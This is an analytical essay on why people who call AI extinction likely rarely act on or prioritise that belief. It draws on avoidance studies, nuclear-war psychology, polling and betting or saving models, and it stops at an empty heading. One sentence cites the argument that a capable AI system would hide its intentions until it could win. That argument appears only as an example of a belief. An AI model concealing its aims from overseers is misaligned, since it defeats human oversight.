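In an experiment described by Golman and colleagues, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses, HSV-1 and HSV-2. Both are incurable, but most participants considered HSV-2, which is sexually transmitted, more serious. Participants had to give up \$10 to avoid learning a result. Five percent did so to avoid the HSV-1 result, and 16% to avoid the HSV-2 result. Everyone who avoided the HSV-1 result also avoided the HSV-2 result.

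Indifference cannot explain these refusals, because an indifferent person would take the \$10. A general dislike of medical tests would not explain why three times as many people refused the more threatening result. Researchers studying avoidance elsewhere could therefore look for whether people refuse information even when refusing costs them money, and whether they refuse more often when the news could be worse. Still, most participants would not pay \$10 to avoid learning whether they had even the more serious infection.

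Without a test of this kind, researchers can easily overestimate avoidance. Golman and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken an HIV test, 18% never went back for the result, but only 23% of these people, or about 4% of everyone tested, said fear had kept them away. Some of the others may have hidden their fear or failed to recognise it, but counting every uncollected result as avoidance would produce a total more than four times the number who reported fear.

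People can also avoid a conclusion while paying attention to the subject. In a 1967 experiment, Brock and Balloun played speeches masked by static, which listeners could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more during a speech that rejected the link between smoking and cancer than during one that supported it, and non-smokers did the reverse. Someone frightened of AI might similarly seek out articles that call the danger hype. Surveys of how closely people follow AI news would not detect this kind of avoidance.

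### The Norwegian town of Bygdaby

The sociologist Kari Norgaard spent a year in 2000 and 2001 in a Norwegian town of 14,000 people that she calls Bygdaby. Its first snow came two months late that winter. Ice fishing was impossible, the ski industry had to make artificial snow, and newspapers linked the warm weather to global warming. Yet according to the summary of her book at the bookseller Powell's, residents did not write letters to the editor, pressure politicians or use less fossil fuel.

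In *Living in Denial*, Norgaard (2011) attributes this to "socially organized denial". People knew about climate science in the abstract and did not dispute it, but they kept it separate from their political, social and private lives. In Norgaard's account, they did this together, through shared norms about which subjects and feelings belonged in everyday conversation. In a review for environmental journalists, Spencer quotes Norgaard's phrase for this state, "knowing yet not knowing". According to Skeptical Science, a climate science website, rural Norway is a good place to study this kind of denial because people there had seen relatively little of the organised misinformation that influenced opinion in the United States.

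The best evidence that residents were turning away from something painful is what they told Norgaard. In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, an excerpt from the book, Norgaard recounts that one man held his hands in front of his eyes as he said, "People want to protect themselves a bit." The climate researcher Mike Hulme writes in *My 2011 'Climate Book of the Year'* that Norgaard noticed guilt, helplessness and fear of the future when people were confronted with climate change.

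If similar norms apply to AI, people willing to talk about extinction may stay quiet because nobody around them mentions it. A study that tests people individually could then find little avoidance even though people rarely discuss the subject in public. Expressed concern could also spread quickly once the subject became normal to discuss, without anyone becoming more frightened.

Norgaard observed silence and inaction, but denial is only one possible explanation for them. According to Hulme, residents could not connect abstract knowledge with everyday experience and so did not know what to do. People can be unsure how to respond to a danger without avoiding the thought of it. A town of 14,000 also has almost no influence on the global climate, so residents who said little about it may just have been realistic.

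Hulme quotes a passage from the book that says the residents were politically active on behalf of the wider world. Norgaard can fairly argue that, since they were not apathetic in general, their silence on climate change needs a special explanation. However, the other causes may have given them something more definite to do. Harding (2015), in a review also titled *Living in Denial*, interprets the case as self-deception and says that residents had many motives to deceive themselves, but having a motive does not show that they did so. A comparison with a similar town where the warming was less threatening, or where people had an effective way to respond, would be better evidence than a year in one place.

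### Psychic numbing and nuclear war

Nuclear war is probably the closest precedent for AI extinction, because people caused the danger, it could kill almost everyone, and one citizen can do little about it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s, argued that the public had responded with "psychic numbing". He defines this in Public Seminar, an online magazine, as a reduced capacity or inclination to feel. On his account, the mind instinctively shies away from destruction on such an unprecedented scale, and authorities often encourage this. In Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, an interview, he says that numbing would have occurred even without official efforts to calm people. (Other writers use the phrase for people's failure to feel more as the number of deaths rises, as in a chapter from the Hoover Institution.)

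*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found much the same gap as the one for AI. Residents of Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and a Chicago sample put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing to prevent it beyond telling pollsters they supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who went on with her normal life despite a one-in-three chance of dying. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was suppressing her fear.

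Fiske doubted that the second description fit the public. She warned researchers about the false consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people share one's own attitudes. A psychologist who feels that nuclear war is urgent may assume that everyone does, and so conclude that calm people must be burying their fear. Therapists had found deep anxiety in some people, but those people were not typical of the population. Fiske thought most citizens were calm because the issue was rarely on their minds and they did not believe they could affect it.

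Some groups in the studies considered nuclear war likely but were not very anxious about it. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought war was probable but reported little worry because they believed they could live through it. Altruistic fatalists, as one study called them, thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, so they tried to do good in the meantime. They also reported little anxiety. Both groups' other beliefs explain why they were calm, without the numbness that Lifton could attribute to them.

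Antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day and had unusually detailed mental images of it. This is evidence against the idea that vivid images of disaster generally drive people away from the subject. But the activists also believed that citizens could prevent a war, which may have made the images bearable. In the formula, information had a higher $V$ for them because they could use it.

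*The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack, provided a rough large-scale test of avoidance when it was broadcast in the United States in November 1983. According to Fiske, both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more afterwards, probably because of the huge media coverage. People were also far less likely to say that they put the threat out of their minds, which implies that some had been doing so. Those who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information. The studies Fiske reviewed mainly found more thought and more questions, whereas the coverage should have led many people to turn away if terror had been keeping most of the public from the subject. The extra attention faded after several weeks, and the film had no measurable effect on people's views about nuclear policy.

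More recent polls do not suggest that many people want to remain ignorant either. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that 60% of Americans say they are interested in learning more about US nuclear weapons policy. When asked what they would like to learn, 22% of these people mentioned the effects of the weapons, arguably the most frightening part of the subject. Many of those who express an interest may never follow it up. People also seem willing to admit fear. In a YouGov poll, 46% said the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years, and most were worried about experiencing one.

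### What open questions can show

*The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick, 1986) used experiments to compare open and closed questions about the nuclear threat. The comparison is relevant to avoidance because only the closed question mentions the danger.

Someone who avoids thinking about nuclear war and someone who has just forgotten about it would give the same answers. Neither would bring it up unprompted, but both could tick it on a list. A higher share on the closed question would therefore not by itself show avoidance. Forgetting is the simpler explanation, since a list also reminds people of problems that frighten nobody. Avoidance would become more plausible if the gap between the two questions were larger for frightening problems than for dull ones that get equal news coverage.

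Krosnick later helped test whether the wording of an open question matters. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), Yeager, Larson and colleagues asked 906 US adults one of four open questions, assigned at random, in September 2009. The table shows how many people named each problem first when asked the usual question and the version that differed most from it.

| Problem named first | Usual question: the country's most important problem today | Other version: the world's most serious future problem if nobody acts |
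|---|---|---|
| Economy or unemployment | 49% | 10% |
| Global warming or the environment | 1% | 25% |
| Terrorism | 2% | 10% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0% | 2% |

Neither question offered a list, so the quarter who named the environment thought of it themselves. Most of them were probably not suppressing the subject, because they brought it up as soon as a question allowed for it. The usual question had asked about the country and the present day. In a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November, the share who named the environment was 2% with the usual question and 21% with the other. But naming a problem to a pollster is much easier than raising it with neighbours, so these results are compatible with the norms Norgaard describes.

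Nuclear weapons stayed near the bottom with both wordings. The Cold War had been over for nearly two decades, and many people may have considered other dangers more pressing, although a supporter of Lifton could say that people were still too numb to mention nuclear weapons.

The answers about AI resemble those about the environment. Hardly anyone named AI in Gallup's poll about the country's problems, but about a quarter of the Existential Risk Observatory's latest sample did when asked for likely causes of human extinction. That question makes AI much easier to name, but respondents were still willing to bring up the danger themselves. AI's low share in Gallup's poll is therefore poor evidence that people are avoiding the thought of the danger.

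### Testing avoidance of AI risk

Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous can accuse a calm person of denial and treat the person's protests as further proof. Lifton's remark in Public Seminar that nuclear complacency "is never as great as it may appear" can be misused in this way. A sceptic could likewise claim that people who campaign about AI risk avoid reassuring evidence because they have built their careers and friendships around the danger. Neither claim deserves much weight unless its supporters can say what result would prove them wrong.

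Most of the evidence on whether people avoid the subject of AI risk is indirect. Messages about existential risk did badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, but people can willingly read a message and still not be persuaded. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, those who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates of the danger. We would expect the opposite if belief in the danger mainly drove people away from the subject, although thinking about it may have raised their estimates.

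A more direct study could adapt the herpes experiment. Researchers would first ask 3,000 people how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction and how distressing they find the thought. Two weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, they would offer each person one of three five-minute articles, chosen at random: a grim article on how AI could end humanity, a reassuring one arguing that the danger is small, or a dull one on office software. Each offer would include an accurate one-sentence summary, so that people knew what they were refusing. Half would get \$10 for reading the article, and the other half would get nothing.

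| Comparison | If people avoid the danger | If the subject just doesn't interest them |
|---|---|---|
| Grim article, \$10 or nothing | Some refuse even for \$10 | Almost everyone reads it for \$10 |
| Grim or dull article, both for \$10 | More people refuse the grim one | Refusals are about equal |
| Grim or reassuring article, both unpaid | People prefer the reassuring one | People skip both about equally |
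| Who refuses the grim article for \$10 | Mostly people who find extinction both likely and distressing | No particular group |

The most important comparison is among people who call extinction likely. If about a quarter of the sample do, as in The Argument's poll, each of the six groups of 500 would contain only about 125 of them. If 16% of those people refused the grim article and 10% refused the dull one, the difference would be about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. So the researchers would have to recruit extra people with this belief.

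If these people read the grim article for \$10 as readily as the dull one, strong avoidance could not explain much of the gap between their answers and their priorities. Suppose instead that 16% refused to read it out of distress, the same share that refused the HSV-2 result. In The Argument's poll, about 93% of those who called extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. Even if everyone who refused was in that group, avoidance this strong would account for only about a sixth of it. Counting people who would skip the article if unpaid but read it for \$10 could raise that share. Judging by the evidence from nuclear war, though, most of those who leave AI off their lists probably aren't avoiding the thought.

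## Why might a worried voter still rank AI low?

A voter can worry sincerely about AI and still rank it low, because a ranking records only the order of her concerns. Even if alarming news doubled her worry about AI, its rank would not rise as long as the issues above it, such as prices and health care, still worried her more.

NBC News (2026) interviewed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March 2026, and 57% said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits (Smith, 2026). Asked for the two most important issues facing the country, 48% chose inflation and the cost of living, 36% threats to democracy, and 25% immigration and border security. AI was not among the nine issues listed, and only 1% of voters volunteered another issue. Many of the 57% may have been quite worried about AI, but they could choose only two issues, and one was probably the cost of living.

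### Personal stakes and issue publics

*Government policy and citizen passion* (Krosnick, 1990) describes the American public as a collection of small "issue publics", each of people who care passionately about one issue. Most Americans belong to very few of them. People join one because of self-interest, the groups they identify with or their deeply held values. Members think about their issue often, see the candidates as far apart on it, and tend to choose between them on that basis.

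Self-interest is unlikely to create an issue public around extinction, because extinction threatens everyone and so gives no group a special stake in preventing it. Translators who are losing work to AI, by contrast, share a stake in protecting their jobs. Values could still bring people together over extinction, as they have in the communities that constantly discuss AI risk, but these communities are small.

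Political scientists disagree about whether issue importance affects votes in the way Krosnick describes. Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn't actually affect their vote* (2024) summarises work by Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison, who examined seven US election studies from 1980 to 2008 and ran an experiment that randomly varied two candidates' positions on five issues. They found little evidence that a candidate's position counted for more when voters called the issue important. If they are right, how voters rank AI doesn't show whether a candidate's position on it would affect their votes.

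### News coverage

Researchers who study agenda setting argue that news coverage influences which issues people think about, even when it doesn't change their opinions. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020) point out in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* that people asked for their most important issue often name one they have heard a lot about, which may not matter to them personally. A worried voter could therefore fail to name AI because the week's news was about something else.

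Google searches, a rough measure of public interest, suggest that people responded more to news of one boy's death than to a warning about human extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" were very low even at their peak in late May 2023, when CAIS released its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero until then, rose at the same time.

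However, news coverage alone hasn't made AI a leading issue. AI has been prominent since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but hardly anyone named it as the country's top problem in Gallup's June 2026 poll. Much of the coverage is about products and share prices, which give voters no particular reason to see AI as a problem.

### Two parties and no clear choice

Voters can use an issue to choose between parties only if they think the parties differ on it. In the NBC poll, most saw no such difference on AI.

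| Which party would do a better job on... | Named one party | Both about the same | Neither good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 39% | 24% | 33% |
| The economy | 80% | 7% | 12% |
| Border security | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Health care | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The 39% split almost evenly, with 20% preferring the Republicans and 19% the Democrats. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster whose firm helped conduct the survey, told Smith that AI was "up for grabs".

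Wlezien's model of how voters judge politicians shows why this matters. With the exponent set to 1, and ignoring everything except the issues, a voter's preference for the Democrats over the Republicans is

$$U_D - U_R = B\sum_j b_j\left(|S_j-D_j| - |S_j-R_j|\right),$$

where $D_j$ and $R_j$ are the parties' positions on issue $j$ and the other symbols mean the same as before. Take a voter who gives AI a weight of 0.9 and health care a weight of 0.1. On AI, both parties are 5 units from what she wants, so AI adds $0.9 \times (5-5) = 0$. On health care, the Democrats are 2 units away and the Republicans 4, which adds $0.1 \times (2-4) = -0.2$. Since $B$ is negative, she prefers the Democrats, and her reason is entirely health care, although she cares nine times as much about AI.

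How pollsters ask about AI can hide this indifference. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% thought the Republicans would. Only 3% gave any other answer, compared with 61% in the NBC poll. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven weeks. It is more likely that Fox's question led people to pick a side and that many chose out of party loyalty, since 84% of Republicans picked their own party.

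The lack of a party difference on AI is a better explanation for its small effect on votes than for its low ranking. Voters can call an issue the country's biggest problem even when they think both parties are useless on it. In an NBC poll from May 1994, 67% of adults said that the parties were about the same on crime or that neither was good, a larger share than said so about AI in 2026. But crime was not a neglected issue, since Congress passed a major crime bill that year.

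Voters may also see no difference between candidates on AI because they already rank the issue low. In Krosnick's account, the people who see candidates as far apart on an issue are those who care about it, so some of NBC's respondents may have seen no difference because they had never looked for one.

If the parties take opposing sides on AI, many voters may adopt their party's position instead of choosing a party by its position. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) interviewed the same people twice and found that party cues were less likely to change their views on issues they considered important. Few people consider AI a leading issue, so a party leader could probably change many people's minds about it.

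### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. WSHU's *Study finds COVID-19 distracted people, forcing climate change to the back burner* (2022) credits the term to Elke Weber, a professor at Princeton. Anthropocene's *Does climate change concern drop during a global pandemic?* (2021) traces the idea's popularity to the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when studies found people more likely to doubt that climate change was real or severe. If the hypothesis is correct, a jump in fuel prices should make voters less worried about AI.

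The pandemic was an unusually good test of whether new worries displace older ones, because a large new worry arrived suddenly. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, found that as people became more worried about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about them. A British study described in *Anthropocene* also found no drop in concern about climate change.

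WSHU reports that political scientists at Stony Brook University found the pandemic had reduced attention to climate change, and presents this as evidence for a finite pool of worry. Sisco and colleagues also found reduced attention, but it supports the hypothesis only if worry fell too. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, which analyses the emotions in nearly 24 million tweets, describes the survey evidence as favouring a limited pool of attention over a limited pool of worry.

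None of these studies was about AI, but a limit on attention would fit the polls on AI fairly well. A war or rising prices would draw voters' attention away from AI without changing their stated concern. They would still tell YouGov they were concerned about extinction, but name other problems to Gallup. This fit is weak evidence, though, because respondents who can name only one problem have to leave out the others whether or not their attention is limited.

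### Which AI dangers move people

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to learn which messages about AI's dangers would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

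Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times. A simple way to score a message in this kind of test is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

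Jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also did well, and their scores varied less. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People were more likely to pick the other three themes as least compelling, and existential risk came last. The mental health average was low mainly because of one message about an AI therapist, and without it the theme scored about zero.

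In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. This is milder than the abstract's claim that it did worst in every group. Preferences also varied by group. For instance, people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, while weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

The paper's theory that reminders of death make people reject a message does not easily explain the weapons result. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they scored higher than mental health and inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about global security raised the weapons scores. If so, people respond to a deadly danger when it resembles one they already take seriously, and they may respond less to existential risk because it seems remote.

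The method only measures how the messages compare with each other. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores must balance out around zero. Some messages would get negative scores even if all 18 were good enough to make people phone their representative, and some would get positive scores even if none were. The test shows that people find job losses a better reason to act than extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction fails to move them.

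The researchers also did not observe anyone taking action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most compelling theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. Each theme had only three messages, so a badly written one can lower the theme's score, as happened with mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few messages and have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

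The paper also draws on a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. In June 2025, the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

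Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure, and not as a problem in itself. This could explain some of AI's low rank, since a worker who fears that AI will take her job may choose "unemployment" from a list of issues. It explains less well why voters who fear extinction would rank AI low, because extinction doesn't fit under any other issue on the list.

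### Reasons for rejecting the priority statement

Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 US adults on Prolific whether they agreed with the CAIS statement and why. The researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme, counting some comments under more than one. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. Another 8.8% said humans would keep AI under control, 8.8% mentioned its benefits, and only 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction.

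Many people who mentioned other priorities were objecting to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone can hold that view and still want governments to reduce the danger from AI. The CAIS statement prompted the comparison, so the 36% might have been lower if it had mentioned only AI.

Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities suggests this is because many of the comments were about climate change and other progressive causes, but the researchers had not predicted the difference and want to confirm it with a larger sample.

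The "not yet" answers are reasonable only if people will have time to deal with a danger that is decades away once it gets close, which they won't if the precautions themselves take decades. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents went from "AI can't do this today" to "we needn't worry about it now" without explaining why later would be soon enough.

The 36% is only about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed, and the sample was not weighted to match the US population. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may invent plausible ones when asked. The researchers did not sort the comments of people who agreed with the statement.

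### People who never mention the danger

Competition from other issues can explain why a worried voter ranks AI fifth or twentieth, but not why the voter would leave it off a list with no length limit. Gallup's question comes closest to allowing a long list, though people gave fewer than 1.4 answers on average, so a voter who ranked AI third would usually not have mentioned it.

A pollster could test whether other issues crowd out AI by asking people who say AI is likely to cause extinction to name every national problem they can think of. If most of them eventually mention AI, other issues are probably crowding it out. If they run out of problems without mentioning AI, competition from other issues doesn't explain why they left it out.

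The search data suggest that many people who say AI is likely to cause extinction hold that belief only weakly. A voter who spends the day worrying about rent can still look up AI and extinction in the evening. Yet very few people have searched for "AI extinction", even when the danger was in the news. Some may have used other words or got their information elsewhere. But a person who calls extinction likely and never raises it, looks it up or talks about it isn't just giving it a low priority, and may hardly believe it.

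## Does failing to act on a belief show that it is not held?

When someone calls extinction likely and then never mentions it again, it is natural to doubt that they believe it. Critics of people who worry about AI often turn this doubt into a general argument:

1. Anyone who believed that AI might well end humanity would do X.
2. You do not do X.
3. So you do not believe it.

X might be emptying a pension, borrowing heavily, betting against the stock market or leaving a job to campaign. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second, that the person has not done X, is usually easy to check, so the argument depends on whether a sincere believer would do X.

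Even if a believer should do X and doesn't, critics often run together three different conclusions: that the person is insincere, that the person is inconsistent, or that the claim is false. A doctor who smokes shows the difference. She is sincere when she tells patients that smoking causes cancer, she is inconsistent because she ignores her own advice, and smoking causes cancer whatever she does. (Whether an inconsistent person fully believes what they say depends on the theory of belief, and Schwitzgebel would put many such people in between.)

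The economist Tyler Cowen applies the argument to the stock market. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he asks why effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, do not "short" the market if they fear AI. Shorting means holding investments that gain when prices fall. Cowen recommends put options, which give the owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. A put with a fixed price far below today's is cheap but pays out only after a large fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests spending \$5,000 or \$10,000 a year on such puts and keeping the rest of one's money in ordinary investments.

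Cowen draws all three conclusions. He accuses people with these views of inconsistency when he says that shorting would be "hedging not gambling" for them. He comes close to accusing them of insincerity when he says he suspects that those who refuse to buy puts sense "deep down" that AI won't be so bad. He also argues that predictions of doom are false, saying that market prices don't support them. This last argument has to rest on what investors know, because whether worried people buy puts doesn't change how dangerous AI is.

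### How much less would a believer save?

Saving is the easiest case to work out. Suppose that Maria, the voter who calls extinction likely but still pays into her pension, lives for two periods of equal length. She earns $y$ in the first, saves $s$ of it, and lives on her savings in the second. She thinks there is a chance $p$ that she will die before the second period begins. Savings earn no interest, and she has no preference for spending sooner rather than later. Her satisfaction in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, so each extra dollar matters less the more she already has. She chooses $s$ to maximise

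$$\ln(y-s) + (1-p)\ln s.$$

At the best choice, a dollar is worth the same to her in either period:

$$\frac{1}{y-s} = \frac{1-p}{s}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \frac{s}{y} = \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

With no risk of death, she saves half her income because the two periods are equally long. Few people save that much, so we can give the second period a smaller weight, at which someone who expects to survive saves 10%. The last column of the table shows the results.

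| Chance of dying before the second period | Share saved with two equal periods | Share saved by someone who would otherwise save 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 47% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |

An AI researcher who gives the median answer of 10% would cut her saving from 10% of her salary to about 9%, a change too small to notice in her bank account. The change may be even smaller, because the survey question had no deadline and also covered disempowerment, which people might live through and need money for.

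Timing matters because $p$ is the chance of dying before she needs the money. Someone who believes extinction is 90% likely by 2100, with the same risk every year from 2026, should put the chance at about 14% in the next five years and 61% in the next thirty. This belief gives a 35-year-old much more reason to change her retirement plans than a 60-year-old, who has little.

More risk-averse people also respond less to the chance of death. At a 90% chance of death, Maria saves 9% of her income if her satisfaction is logarithmic (a relative risk aversion of 1), but 24% if it levels off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2). In a model by the blog Model Thinking, excerpted in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), the chance of death also has much less influence on how fast people spend their money when they are very averse to risk.

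Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI is very likely to wipe out everything of value if companies build it soon, still tells worried readers to save most of what they otherwise would. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he notes that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax. Saving too much is therefore much easier to undo, once a person becomes convinced that the end is near, than spending everything and then surviving. He also thinks that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a few weeks or months and then feels empty.

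Some people have acted on this kind of belief. Mowshowitz mentions that RAND Corporation employees who planned US nuclear strategy did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. Their behaviour was good evidence that they meant what they said, but it was not evidence that a nuclear war was coming.

### Would a believer bet against the stock market?

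A high chance of death is not in itself a reason to short the market. In Model Thinking's model, people who expect doom hold the same mix of shares and bonds as everyone else, because dying early makes future returns less valuable but doesn't make shares worse than bonds. The model assumes that returns follow the same pattern every year, but Cowen argues that they won't. He expects prices to fall once other investors realise that doom might be coming, well before it arrives.

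The writer Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Shorting would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) makes a similar point. People worried about AI have mostly given him optimistic investment tips, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Like the optimists, they expect AI to become extremely powerful, so for an investor the view opposed to both is that AI is a bubble.

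Cowen has a good answer to part of this. Buying Nvidia shares is a bet that AI will be powerful, not that it will be deadly, and the shares can earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about both. People can also own both shares and puts. His main disagreement with Chivers is about how a catastrophe would unfold. If AI causes several visible disasters first, prices could fall while there is still time to collect on a bet against the market, but no one will collect if people notice nothing until AI systems control the infrastructure.

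In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen calls the second view absurd, though not self-contradictory. People who hold it are already worried, so he asks why nobody else would become worried as the evidence grows. This is a strong objection to someone who expects mounting warning signs, but a weaker one to someone whose worry comes from a general argument, such as the argument that a capable AI system would hide its intentions until it could win. That person might expect no new evidence.

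Rohit Krishnan started closer to Cowen's position and moved away from it. On his blog, Strange Loop Canon, he argues that a person who refuses to trade must believe both that they are right and that they can't persuade others in time. He considers belief in a completely undetectable catastrophe unfalsifiable. But he concludes that people who can predict neither the path nor the date have very little to bet on, though they can still try to change minds.

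How much a believer gains from puts also depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is. In an invented example, a put pays 50 times its price if the market crashes this year, and ordinary crashes have a 2% chance, so the price is fair. Ben gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next ten years, or about 1% a year. He thinks a third of such catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to collect. This raises his estimate of the total chance of a crash to about 2.3%, which makes a dollar of puts worth about \$1.17 to him. If the seller charges \$1.20 for them, Ben has no reason to buy. If he gave AI catastrophe a 90% chance over the same ten years, the puts would be worth about \$2.50 to him, and his failure to buy any would be harder to explain.

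Uncertainty about timing is less of an obstacle than it looks, but it does matter. In Bet On It's *How to Stay Solvent Longer Than the Market Can Stay Irrational*, the economist Bryan Caplan suggests repeatedly making a small bet against the market. In his example, the market starts at 100 and each year has an even chance of rising 20% or plunging to 50. Someone who shorts \$10,000 of shares each year loses \$2,000 whenever the market rises, so savings of \$100,000 would last her a long time. If the crash comes after three rising years, she is still about \$1,100 ahead. After four, she is about \$400 behind. The chance of four rises in a row is only 1 in 16 here, but a person who thinks AI could cause a crash at any time in the next thirty years has to expect many more losing years than that.

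### Bets on the end of the world

A few people have made real bets in which the believer is paid first and repays the money if humanity survives. In January 2017, Caplan (2017) made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Caplan paid \$100 at once. Yudkowsky will owe him \$200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, meaning that some biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

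The money doubles in 13 years, so the annual interest rate after inflation is

$$\left(\frac{200}{100}\right)^{1/13} - 1 \approx 5.5\%.$$

If Yudkowsky values a dollar equally in 2017 and 2030, and would otherwise neither borrow nor save, he expects to gain from the bet only if he thinks the chance of having to repay is below 50%. The bet therefore seems to show that he put the chance of extinction by 2030 above 50%.

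But extinction would cancel a bank loan too. A US mortgage cost about 4% a year in early 2017, or roughly 2% after inflation. Someone who borrowed \$100 at that rate would owe about \$129 in 2030, and would owe it only if the world survived. Taking \$100 out of savings that earn 2% after inflation costs the same \$129. Anyone with either option should refuse Caplan's terms however pessimistic they are, because they can have the same \$100 for less. (The same is true of the \$313 loan that a researcher might offer Maria.)

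In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan likewise sees his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Caplan had won all his previous public bets, and the terms state that Yudkowsky also hoped to use Caplan's talent for winning bets to keep the world from ending. However seriously Yudkowsky meant that, the bet is better evidence that he was willing to stand by his view in public than of how likely he thought the end of the world was.

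*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who received \$250 and will owe \$500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. Depending on when in 2026 Caplan paid him, the interest rate is between 19% and 24% a year after inflation, closer to a credit card rate than a mortgage rate. One of Caplan's readers wondered why believers don't bet much larger sums. Trust is probably part of the reason. The other side may never get the money back if the believer spends it, but a believer who sets aside enough to repay it gets almost no enjoyment from the loan.

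Caplan argues that people who took their pessimism seriously would "obviously" borrow huge amounts to enjoy their last years. The savings model can test this. Suppose Maria has the same income in both periods and must repay $R$ dollars, after inflation, for each dollar she borrows. Her first borrowed dollar is worth having only if

$$(1-p)R < 1.$$

Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years should take out a ten-year loan only if the real interest rate is below about 1% a year. At a 50% chance, the limit is about 7%, and at 90% it is about 26%. So Caplan's "obviously" is right about someone who is 90% sure of extinction within ten years and can find a lender, but wrong about someone who sees a 10% chance, who would therefore turn down most loans.

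Mowshowitz adds that a borrower who intends to repay a loan due in 2033, if the world is still there, has to start preparing now. The loan therefore gives her much less extra money to spend than it seems to. He advises against large debts other than a mortgage, even for people who consider extinction almost certain by 2050, because the debts may well come due first.

People can avoid some of these problems by betting on something that would happen before extinction. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked \$60,000 against \$240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these odds, a bettor who cares only about expected winnings would take MacAskill's side if they put the chance above 20%. The bet tests whether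 people believe what they say about fast growth, but it doesn't test what they believe about extinction, since AI could speed up growth without killing everyone.

### What one person can change

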